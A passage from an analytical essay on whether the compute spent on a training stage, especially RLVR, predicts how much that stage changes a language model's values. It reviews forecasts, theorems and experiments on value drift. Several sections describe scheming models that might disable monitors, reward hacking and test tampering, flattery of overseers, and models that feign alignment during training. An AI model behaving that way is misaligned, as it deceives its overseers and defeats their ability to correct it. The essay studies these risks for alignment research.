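Byrnes largely agreed. He wrote that he didn't know how to bound the rate from first principles, though some empirical data now existed. But he objected to the idea that pretraining supplies only facts. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model can use tools, the same text prediction can become goal-directed action.

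He also considered it a bad sign that a comparatively small contribution from RLVR had already caused visible alignment problems. It may well be, but it also counts against the premise that the stage with the most optimisation decides dispositions. If such a small contribution can noticeably change a model's conduct, then the size of a contribution is a poor guide to its influence on values.

### Amount of training and choice of reward

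*AI 2027*, a forecast scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo wrote with several others, describes in more detail how long tasks could change a model. In the scenario, developers successfully train a fictional model called Agent-3 to be helpful, harmless and honest. They then train it to act as an agent, which gradually distorts that identity. Its idea of honesty might loosen until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie, or it might keep the same idea of honesty but give it less weight relative to finishing the task.

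The scenario also describes how a model could come to pursue a means as an end. Gathering information, building up resources and flattering the people in charge help on many tasks. At first the model does these things to be a better assistant, and reasons each time about how they serve that aim. This reasoning uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes it. The model then pursues information and resources for their own sake. Its successor, Agent-4, goes through a far larger run of training on long tasks, and by the end the original identity is unrecognisable.

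In a later discussion of Anthropic's persona selection model, Kokotajlo tied this change to compute. He wrote that agency training starts to have a significant effect as its compute comes to exceed that used for pretraining. He expects the Assistant to persist, rather than be replaced by a different persona, but to end up resembling no character in the pretraining data. He accepted a comparison with the forelimbs of mammals, which have a common origin but have become very different. This conflicts with the small-data view, because choosing well among existing characters wouldn't help much if later training could reshape the chosen one without limit.

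Yet the mechanisms in the scenario depend on what the reward favours. Kokotajlo gives an example of two traits that go through the same amount of training. Never threatening to kill users should survive, because it doesn't lower the model's helpfulness score. Considering whether a task is part of an unethical scheme, and refusing if it is, may lower the score, so training may weaken that habit.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* relies more directly on the amount of compute. It argues that reinforcement learning now uses about as much compute as pretraining, or more, on very different data, so the character chosen earlier can drift in ways that are hard to predict. Public disclosures support the claim about compute for a few models at most, such as Cursor's coding models and perhaps Grok 4. The essay also attributes the drift partly to the difference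 in data, which would matter however much compute was used.

*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* points to reasoning models that outperform GPT-4.5 with fewer parameters, and infers that they must be doing something other than simulating a persona. Their performance is evidence of new skill but only weak evidence of new values. The same essay concedes that Claude had a somewhat similar persona after RLVR.

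Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes most of the misalignment it describes to incentives. When a task is hard to check, the grader tends to reward work that looks successful, so the model learns to produce it. If this diagnosis is right, developers would do better to improve the grading than to shorten the training. But the essay does not settle how much of the problem would remain with perfect grading, because the structure of some tasks might itself reward such behaviour.

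Redwood, which researches AI safety, is also the source of the behavioral selection model. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains it through "cognitive patterns", the internal processes that drive a model's actions. Training selects among these patterns according to the actions they cause. To predict which pattern will be in charge after training, one draws a graph of the possible consequences of its actions and asks which pattern would do most to get itself selected. The follow-up describes three prominent candidates:

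- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or wants to keep its influence over the model, as an end in itself.
- A schemer wants the same influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives that happened to earn reward in training, such as special-casing the tests or flattering the user.

The best-adapted versions of all three would act identically in training, cheating whenever cheating was rewarded, so more training of the same kind can't select among them. Their behaviour would differ later. A schemer given more power might disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge would probably not carry out a strategy so unlike anything in its training.

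This limits what it could mean for the dominant objective to win. With enough training, that objective may well settle how the AI acts in situations like those it was scored on. But this leaves open why the AI acts that way, and so what it will do elsewhere. According to the follow-up, the model also leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, which could turn out to be their main cause.

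### A theorem about data size

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to stating the premise formally. It treats training as data compression. A model that assigns a token probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Minimising the usual training loss is therefore the same as compressing the training text as far as possible.

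They represent a data set as a tree that branches at every token, and assume that a model can capture the tree only down to a depth that grows with the model's size. If a model trains on several data sets, it compresses all of them together. The probability it learns for each branch is an average in which every data set counts in proportion to its size:

pooled probability = Σ p_i |D_i| / Σ |D_i|

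The theorem concerns three data sets. D₁ is large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is much smaller and stands for alignment, and D₃ is a still smaller set used for later fine-tuning. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two, after a normalisation that makes them comparable. Then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where l = |D₃| / |D₂| and k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, later fine-tuning worsens the fit to the alignment data about *k* times as fast as it worsens the fit to the pretraining data. For a trillion tokens of pretraining and an alignment set the size of LIMA's, about 750,000 tokens, *k* is more than a million. (The paper's printed definition of the normalised rate subtracts it from a constant, which would make larger values better. The paper's discussion treats larger values as worse, and the theorem makes sense only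 on that reading.)

Ji and colleagues compare the data sets to two springs joined end to end, with a larger data set corresponding to a stiffer spring. The same force acts on both springs, so the stiffer one stretches less. The researchers call this effect elasticity. It supports the optimistic forecast that models should stay close to what they learned from human text, but it also suggests that the effects of a small alignment set are unlikely to last.

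Their experiments test two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a model should move back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. The team fine-tuned Llama models on a data set split into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They then trained the first checkpoint on responses generated by the third, which moves it forward, and the third on responses generated by the first, which moves it back. The table gives the training loss for moving back, then for moving forward.

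| Fine-tuning data | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

Going back gave the lower loss in all nine cases and in the 18 comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints, which is unlikely to be chance. But the gaps are small on the safety data for the two Llama 2 models, between 0.3% and about 5%. The two directions also use different target texts, which weakens the comparison. If an earlier checkpoint writes more predictable responses, they would be easier to learn even if the model had no pull towards its pretrained state.

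The second prediction is rebound, which means that the further fine-tuning moves a model, the faster opposite fine-tuning should bring it back. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones (unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers). Models with more positive training started out better, fell faster after a few negative examples, and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the team attributes to the models being close to their pretrained behaviour.

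The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more tokens (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion). The TinyLlama comparison is the closest the paper comes to varying the size of the dominant stage, though the largest token count is only one and a half times the smallest.

The rebound experiment fits the theorem less well than some of the other results. In the spring comparison, ten times as much safety data makes a spring ten times as stiff, so the same disturbance should stretch it less. In the experiment, however, the scores of models trained on more safety data fell faster. Ji and colleagues plausibly attribute this to those models' greater distance from the pretrained state, but that distance is a different quantity from the size of the data set.

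The theorem also rests on assumptions that real training may not satisfy. It assumes that the responses in each data set follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this the theory's main limitation. The theorem also treats the data sets as distinct and independent. Under the persona selection model, they overlap in the most important respect, because pretraining text already contains characters like the one that alignment selects.

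A bigger problem for this question is that the theorem pools the data, so it doesn't account for the order of training. A developer fine-tunes on the last data set after the others, usually without mixing in the earlier data, and the most recent training can then have an effect out of proportion to its size. The team did not test elasticity across full pretraining and alignment, because of the cost.

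Data volume also differs from compute. Training on the same thousand examples ten times takes ten times the compute of a single pass, but the data set stays the same size. In the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, RLVR had a far smaller share of the training tokens than of the GPU-hours, so it would look much weaker by the theorem's measure than by GPU time. RLVR also has no fixed text to compress, since the model writes its own attempts. Using the theorem to predict that a large RLVR stage will override a small character-training stage would require a further argument that the paper doesn't give.

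### When more training changes nothing

A simplified case shows what the inference from amount to influence needs. Suppose a model can respond to a situation in two ways, *a* and *b*, and chooses *a* with probability *p*. The rewards are r_a and r_b, and η is the size of each training step. Basic reinforcement learning changes the log-odds of *a* by an average of

η × p(1 − p) × (r_a − r_b)

per update. The amount of training is the number of updates. If the two rewards are equal, the average change is zero, however many updates the developer makes. Maths problems that honest and dishonest characters solve alike therefore put no pressure on honesty.

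The middle factor matters as well, because training can reinforce only what the model does. If the model cheats once in a million attempts, the push towards cheating is about ten thousand times weaker than if it cheats once in a hundred. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* makes the related argument that reinforcement learning on tasks can teach a model to go to extremes for reward when nothing else in training pushes the other way, but that a robust system of values acquired before RLVR is a promising way round the problem.

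The formula also shows where the dominant-optimisation view is right. Suppose cheating does earn more reward, and the model occasionally tries it. Each success makes the next attempt more probable, so the habit grows slowly at first and faster later. In this simple case, the time before it takes hold is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability, so if cheating starts out a hundred times rarer, it takes about a hundred times as many updates to take hold. Good initial values therefore delay the change but don't prevent it, and the length of the run matters a great deal. To stop the growth altogether, the developer would have to remove the extra reward for cheating or keep training against it.

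Real networks complicate this because many behaviours share the same weights. Training on maths can change how a model responds to a distressed user, even if no reward depended on how it does so. Values can therefore erode even when the objectives don't conflict. But this side effect needn't make the model more reward-seeking, and its size depends on how much the two behaviours overlap inside the network as well as on the length of training.

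*AI 2027* accepts that further training might do little to change a model's real goals once the model has learned to behave as its developers want during training while privately disregarding their intentions. Such a model would score as well as one that shared those intentions. *AI 2027* compares it to a teenager who has learned to smile and nod through lectures on morality, and whose opinions more lectures would hardly affect.

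## Whether compute measures how much a stage teaches

A developer can use a lot of compute on training that doesn't change the model, such as training on maths problems it already solves at every attempt. Some researchers therefore think compute is the wrong unit for comparing stages, because it doesn't measure what the model learns. They have proposed instead measuring the information in the training signal, the change in how often the model succeeds, or the distance its weights or outputs move.

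A replacement for compute would have to meet two conditions to be useful for studying values. A developer should be able to obtain it without retraining the model with one stage altered, and stages that score higher on it should change values more. The proposed measures all come from research on skills, mostly mathematics and code, so any claim that they meet the second condition rests largely on argument rather than direct evidence.

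### Bits per unit of compute

In pretraining, a model can learn from every token, whereas in RLVR it may write thousands of tokens for a single reward. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimated how much information a model can gain in each case. As in Ji and colleagues' compression argument, an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits.

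Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Taking into account how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and using the preceding text lowers it further, because the next token is often easy to guess. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

In RLVR, an episode is one complete attempt at a task. If the check returns only pass or fail, and the model passes with probability *p*, the result carries on average

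H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. As for the length of an episode, DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition in its first version and about 23,000 in a later one, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable figure for early reasoning models. For long agent tasks, he guesses a million.

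The comparison between stages then comes down to a product:

bits per operation = samples per operation × bits per sample

A sample is one token in pretraining and one episode in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, longer episodes reduce the number of samples per unit of compute, and tasks that are much too easy or too hard for the model reduce the information it gets from each sample.

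Suppose a developer trains a model on 10¹³ tokens in pretraining and another 10¹³ in RLVR, with 10,000 tokens per RLVR episode. Pretraining provides about 3 × 10¹³ bits. RLVR's 10⁹ episodes provide at most 10⁹ bits, so roughly half of the compute supplies at most about 0.003% of the information. Generating the attempts takes extra operations, but far too few to matter next to a factor of 30,000. With episodes of a million tokens, RLVR's share of the information would be a hundred times smaller.

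These figures are upper limits on what the model could learn, and it may have learned less. Ord checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4's storage capacity. He assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters of roughly 30 bits each and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token and matches his estimate. But *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites experiments in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored about 0.2 bits per token, and RLVR's share in the example could be as high as 0.05%. The gap between the stages is still very large, but the match Ord found is probably a coincidence.

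Thinking Machines also gives a proof that the ceiling for RLVR is low, at least for the usual family of algorithms, called policy gradients. The update from one episode has the form

G = S × A

where S is the direction in weight space that would make the attempt more probable, and A is the attempt's reward compared with the average of its group. S depends on the model and on what it happened to write. Given the training so far, only A carries any information about what the reward favours. The update therefore can't contain more information about the reward than A does, and if A takes only a few distinct values, that is a few bits, however many weights the model has.

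Other methods can avoid this limit. A developer could score partial success, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. A person could also give the model hints until it solves a problem, and the developer could then train it on the solution with the hints removed. The solution would carry information from the person as well as from the check.

Counting bits instead of operations changes how the stages compare. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, went through 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. The rewards for those 5.3 million attempts could provide at most about 5.3 million bits. The LIMA data set's 750,000 tokens hold 750,000 bits at one bit per token, which Thinking Machines gives as a typical figure for language-model data, or 2.25 million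 at Ord's three bits. LIMA therefore carried between a seventh and two fifths of the information that R1-Zero could have got from its rewards. Yet training on LIMA processed at most 7.5 million tokens, while R1-Zero generated more than five billion even if its attempts averaged only a thousand tokens.

One online commenter suggested a cruder measure, counting how many times each stage scores the model. If RLVR needs about 1,000 tokens per score, it would have to make up 99.9% of training to match pretraining. Another commenter replied that an update still reaches every token of a scored attempt. A third pointed out that current models have noticeably different personalities, which suggests that post-training has a large effect even though it scores the model so few times. Few other observations in the debate concern character. The differences could come from SFT or character training, so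 they don't show that RLVR has a large effect, but they do suggest that the number of scores is a poor guide to a stage's effect.

### What the bits are about

Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps. It sometimes produces strong gains in ten steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. This puzzled one blogger who had accepted the argument from bits, because reinforcement learning should be far slower than pretraining if information determined how fast a model improves.

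The blogger's July 2026 explanation is that the few bits directly concern the objective. Pretraining gives the model information about everything in the text, including the choice between two synonyms and the spelling of a name, and most of this has little to do with completing any particular task. The single bit at the end of an RLVR episode indicates only whether the model succeeded. The model can therefore improve quickly at the task if pretraining has already made it good enough to succeed sometimes. It couldn't learn English this way, because that would take far too many bits.

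*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about SFT and reinforcement learning. When a model makes *k* attempts at a problem, the rewards provide at most *k* bits, and the rest of the text is irrelevant detail. But the rewards mark which attempts to imitate. Over many attempts, the updates to features that lead to success add up, while the updates to irrelevant features cancel out. An example response in SFT has no reward to separate the parts that matter from the rest, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method.

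The blogger adds that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than policy gradients, even though imitation gives a signal at every token. This is hard to explain if more bits always mean more learning. But the account assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants. A coding test that accepts a faked result gives an equally clean signal in favour of faking.

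Ord concedes that a bit about whether a task succeeded may be worth much more than a bit about the wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He suspects that the scarcity of bits makes reinforcement learning narrow rather than weak, so that a model gets much better at the tasks it trains on and improves little elsewhere. But narrow training can still do damage outside its target. In one of Ord's examples, training DeepMind's agents on one Atari game usually impeded their learning of another. RLVR on code may therefore affect a model's manner with distressed users.

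What the bits are about matters even more for values than for skills. The reader who suggested to Byrnes that goals might take very little information pointed out that a complete reinforcement learning script fits in about 500 lines of Python. If a model can already write both an honest and a false report of a failed test, choosing between them takes one bit per occasion, and a general disposition to choose one of them might not take many more. In the simplified persona arithmetic, about twenty bits were enough to overcome odds of a million to one. A stage that supplies a billion bits has ample room for such a change, even if its share of the total is 0.003%. Whether the change happens depends on what the bits favour, which can't be inferred from their number.

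Readers of Byrnes's 2026 argument also asked why companies would use a fifth of their compute on a method that conveys so little information. One of them answered that a company shifts compute between stages until the last unit is worth about the same in each. Pretraining has steeply diminishing returns. If the reducible part of the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, ten times as much compute removes only about 11% of it. Reinforcement learning can then be a good use of compute even if pretraining contributed far more overall. On this reading, compute share measures what developers expect to gain from a little more of each stage, but those gains are mostly skills that customers will pay for.

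### How much likelier a behaviour becomes

Byrnes proposed a different count, which he called bits of selection. If a stage raises the probability of success at a task from p₀ to p₁, it contributes

log₂(p₁ / p₀)

bits. In his example, reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate from 0.1% to 90%, a factor of 900 and so about 10 bits. If a network with random weights would have succeeded once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, pretraining contributed the other 322. This is closer to influence than information per token is, because it measures what the model does before and after a stage. Like the program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured, it comes out small when pretraining has already done most of the work.

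Evidence that the starting rate p₀ often isn't zero comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and gave each model many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt, the expected value is

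1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts will almost always seem incapable when tested once, but it has a 12% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024.

The RLVR models scored higher than the base models when each model had one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During RLVR, the first-attempt score rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

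A simple case shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. RLVR raises the success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to 0.001%. Average first-attempt success goes from 1% to 45%, but with 1,000 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will probably solve only one.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest solvable problems in a set of grade-school questions. The base model and the RLVR model each solved 25 of these problems. The base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of them, and the RLVR model did so for 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding reasoning it could already produce, whereas imitating a stronger model can teach it new reasoning.

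*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, challenges this conclusion. They trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved problems on which the base model failed however many attempts it had. Byrnes was not convinced. He noted that the paper's graphs stop at 256 attempts and offered another explanation for the failures. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed 36% of the time, even though none of the steps is new to it.

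The dispute has continued. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), like ProRL, claims that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model, provided it follows a curriculum. Byrnes also remains open to the possibility.

His example also shows, though, that the measure depends on how long a task one chooses to look at. Going from 10% to 95% counts as 3.2 bits for one step, but the same training counts as 65 bits for the whole problem. Byrnes replies that a random network would also do far worse on the longer task, so pretraining would still account for most of the bits. That is true, but it means that only the ratio between stages is at all stable, and that ratio will favour pretraining for any complicated behaviour, good or bad.

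Suppose a model tampers with the tests in one coding task out of a thousand before RLVR and in nine out of ten afterwards. RLVR contributed 10 bits, as in Byrnes's example, and pretraining contributed hundreds by making the model able to program at all. Yet RLVR clearly had a large effect on the model's conduct. The count also depends on which of two opposite behaviours one measures. If a developer then reduces tampering from 90% back to 0.1%, tasks without tampering rise from 10% to 99.9%, which is only 3.3 bits.

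One could drop the comparison with a random network and record only how often each behaviour occurs before and after a stage. This would be informative about values, but it is a behavioural test at two checkpoints, which is how one observes persistence, and its results can't be calculated from a training budget. Neither Yue and colleagues nor Byrnes applied the measure to values, so it has been used only on problems with checkable answers so far.

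### How far the weights move

Byrnes estimated that RLVR supplies about 0.01% of the information, and inferred that it would also account for about 0.01% of the changes to the weights, unless the two stages had drastically different learning rates. A reader objected that this doesn't follow, because when an attempt succeeds, the update raises the probability of every token in it, much as pretraining on that text would. As a first guess, then, a token of RLVR might change the weights about as much as a token of pretraining. The reader partly withdrew the objection after noticing that Byrnes might have been comparing a whole episode with one pretraining token.

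The form of the update supports the reader's main point. In G = S × A, the factor A carries very little information, but S has a component for every weight in the model. Much of S may be noise that cancels out over many episodes, and the model's own attempts are close to what it would write anyway, which leaves less to change. Both would make the total movement smaller, but how much smaller has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from a count of bits.

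Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after a training stage. Reinforcement learning, in which they include preference methods such as DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. In R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged. When the researchers repeated two of the runs and updated only the weights that had changed before, they got nearly identical models, which did as well or better on the tests. They attribute the small number of changes mainly to training on text that the model might have written itself.

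Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that part of this result comes from the way computers store the weights. The usual format, bfloat16, has little precision, and the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, because the next value up is about 0.004 away. Near 0.001, the next value is less than 0.00001 away, and Mukherjee and colleagues had counted any difference that small as no change. Using a test that detects every change in the stored number, Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, still far more than SFT, which left between 0.6% and 19%.

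The table shows their results for a small model that DeepSeek trained with SFT and for five models that others trained from it with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Method | Data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | mixed | 2.8% |
| DeepScaleR | RLVR | mathematics | 53.8% |
| Archer-Code | RLVR | code | 52.5% |
| DeepCoder | RLVR | code | 45.5% |
| ProRL | RLVR | mixed | 38.4% |
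| ProRL, second version | RLVR | mixed | 36.3% |

The ProRL models, whose training was especially long, changed the most. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports the same tendency within single runs, where the share of unchanged weights gradually fell as reinforcement learning continued. Accuracy meanwhile went up and down, so the number of changed weights wasn't a reliable guide even to the skill the training was meant to improve.

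When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had seemed unaffected also changed. They also cite work in which a more precise number format showed changes in almost all the weights, with no improvement in performance. The weights had been receiving small updates all along, many of them too small to store.

Zhu and colleagues then compared which weights changed in the five reinforcement learning runs in the table. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In one block of the network, the average was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the type of layer, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Training on mathematics and training on code changed many of the same weights. They conclude that the location of the changes depends mainly on the base model and hardly at all on the data. If so,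 researchers probably couldn't tell from the location of the changes whether a run had taught a model to solve problems honestly or to cheat.

The number of weights that change can also differ greatly from the number that need to. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way of fine-tuning a model while keeping its original weights fixed. To each weight matrix W it adds the product of two thin matrices,

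W′ = W + BA

and trains only B and A. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A a single row. Thinking Machines found that rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. In one of the experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for that model has about 3 million parameters in which to store them. In SFT on larger data sets, low-rank adapters ran out of room and fell behind.

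Mukherjee and colleagues, however, found that unrestricted reinforcement learning produces changes of nearly full rank, over 99% of the maximum. The two results are compatible because unrestricted training spreads its changes over many directions, even though far fewer would be enough for the same score. The rank of a change therefore reflects the training method at least as much as what the model learns.

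Morris and colleagues went much further, with a version of LoRA that trains only a handful of numbers, which fixed random matrices then spread across the whole network. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on grade-school maths problems. SFT with 13 numbers reached 83%, and generally needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The gain may be less impressive than it sounds, because in another of the paper's comparisons, whose baseline comes from earlier work, the same model scores 88% on these problems before any further training. The team also acknowledges that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

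Still, if 26 bytes can noticeably improve a model's maths, a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Each of the 13 numbers affects layers throughout the network, so together they could alter the response to any prompt, including ones unrelated to maths. Morris and colleagues tested only maths. Mukherjee and colleagues studied models that had gone through preference training, where values would be more likely to shift, but they tested the retrained copies on logic, science and maths questions. None of these works examines whether the number, location or rank of the changes predicts a change in values.

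### How far the outputs move

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares what two models would write rather than what their weights are. For a model P and a reference model Q, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = average over x written by P of [log P(x) − log Q(x)]

It is zero if the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as P writes more text that Q would have found unlikely. Anyone with both models can estimate it by letting P write responses and scoring them under each. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, explains how developers use it as a brake. They subtract β × KL from the reward, with the model from before reinforcement learning as the reference. In theory, the best possible result of this training is

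π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the brake.

The formula shows how much protection the penalty gives. Suppose one kind of response earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the reference model produces the rewarded kind once in a million times. If β is 0.05, the exponential multiplies the odds of the rewarded kind by e²⁰, or about 485 million. At the optimum, the model would produce it more than 99% of the time. Training may stop far short of the optimum, but a penalty of this size would not by itself preserve a value that conflicts with the reward.

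Many developers have dropped the penalty. Lambert notes that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, were trained without it. But in one open reinforcement learning run without a penalty, the divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes while the reward kept climbing, so even by this measure, more compute did not always mean more change.

Of all the measures, KL has the best evidence that it predicts something beyond the trained task. Lambert reports a result from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on a new task and measured how much they forgot of earlier ones. KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task's data, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning produced less divergence than SFT for the same performance on the new task, because the model learned from text it had written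 itself. Lambert also describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained models to navigate using directions such as north and east, then tested them with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT reduced it to 1.3%.

If later training affects a model's character the way it affects an earlier task, the character should survive RLVR when divergence is low. This is a reasonable hypothesis that a developer could easily test, but these experiments measured the forgetting of skills, not values. The difference may matter because a change in values can be serious even if it shows up in very few responses.

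Suppose a model refuses a certain dangerous request 99% of the time before a stage and 50% of the time afterwards. On that request, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If one prompt in 10,000 contains such a request, the change adds 0.00023 bits to the average over all prompts. Now suppose the model used to open its replies with either of two greetings, equally often, and now always uses one of them. That adds one bit on every prompt. The new greeting would contribute over 4,000 times as much to the average divergence as the loss of half the refusals.

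A developer could avoid this by measuring divergence only on prompts that test values. But the size of the divergence would not show whether the model had become more honest or less, so someone would have to read or score the answers. The developer would then be measuring the shift in values directly and would no longer need a proxy.

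## Experiments that vary one training stage and measure values

Since late 2025, several teams have tested models' values directly by changing one part of training and comparing the resulting models. Most used models with a few billion parameters, which are small enough to train several times. These small-model experiments vary SFT, preference training and pretraining data, but none includes RLVR.

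### Stated opinions during SFT

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how models' answers to contested questions change during post-training. They began with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. They reworded the prompts as questions, grouped them by subject and discarded the factual ones, so a question about whether to stop immigration would qualify but one about its current rate would not. They then sampled 50 questions on each of the 11 remaining topics, which included immigration, abortion, climate change and the death penalty, for a test of 550 questions.

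At regular points during training, the model answers every question five times. GPT-4o reads each answer and estimates the probability that it supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. The model's value on a topic T is the average of these estimates:

v(T) = (P(support), P(neutral), P(oppose))

The classifications seem reliable enough. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them and reported 92% agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

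The team then defined two measures for each stance:

drift magnitude = P(stance) at the end of the stage − P(stance) at the start

drift time = steps until P(stance) nears its extreme value ÷ all steps in the stage

The extreme value is the stance's highest or lowest probability during the stage, and "near" means within that value's 95% confidence interval. A drift time of 0.09 means that after 9% of the stage, the model was already about as neutral (or as supportive) as it would become during the stage.

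Bhatia and colleagues applied SFT to four base models, Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. They compared WildChat, a data set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, with Alpaca, a data set of instructions and responses that a language model generated. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

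These shifts match the opinions in the data. Of the WildChat examples that touched on the test topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both data sets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach opinions. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the responses and often declined to take sides. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers, so some of the neutrality the test measures is a tendency not to answer.

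Since the models start from the same base and differ in their SFT data, the comparison measures the influence of that data. The difference in run length is unlikely to explain the result, although WildChat has about 256,000 training examples and Alpaca about 47,000. The WildChat model had become neutral by 9% of the way through its run. At the published batch size, that is about 540 updates, or half as many as in the entire Alpaca run. More than 5,000 further updates had little effect.

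Those 540 updates contain about 69,000 conversations, far more than LIMA's thousand, so the early shift doesn't prove that a tiny data set is enough. The shift could have happened sooner, though, because the team saved the WildChat models only every 500 updates.

### Preference training and the value gap

The team next gave the SFT models preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of responses. They compared DPO with PPO and SimPO. They ran PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Like DPO, SimPO trains on pairs of responses, but its training signal fades once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

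The models' stances mostly changed little after SFT. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13 after training on UltraFeedback with any of the algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal or absent, but this is less accurate for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. Both increases were larger than the increase in support for immigration after training on Alpaca.

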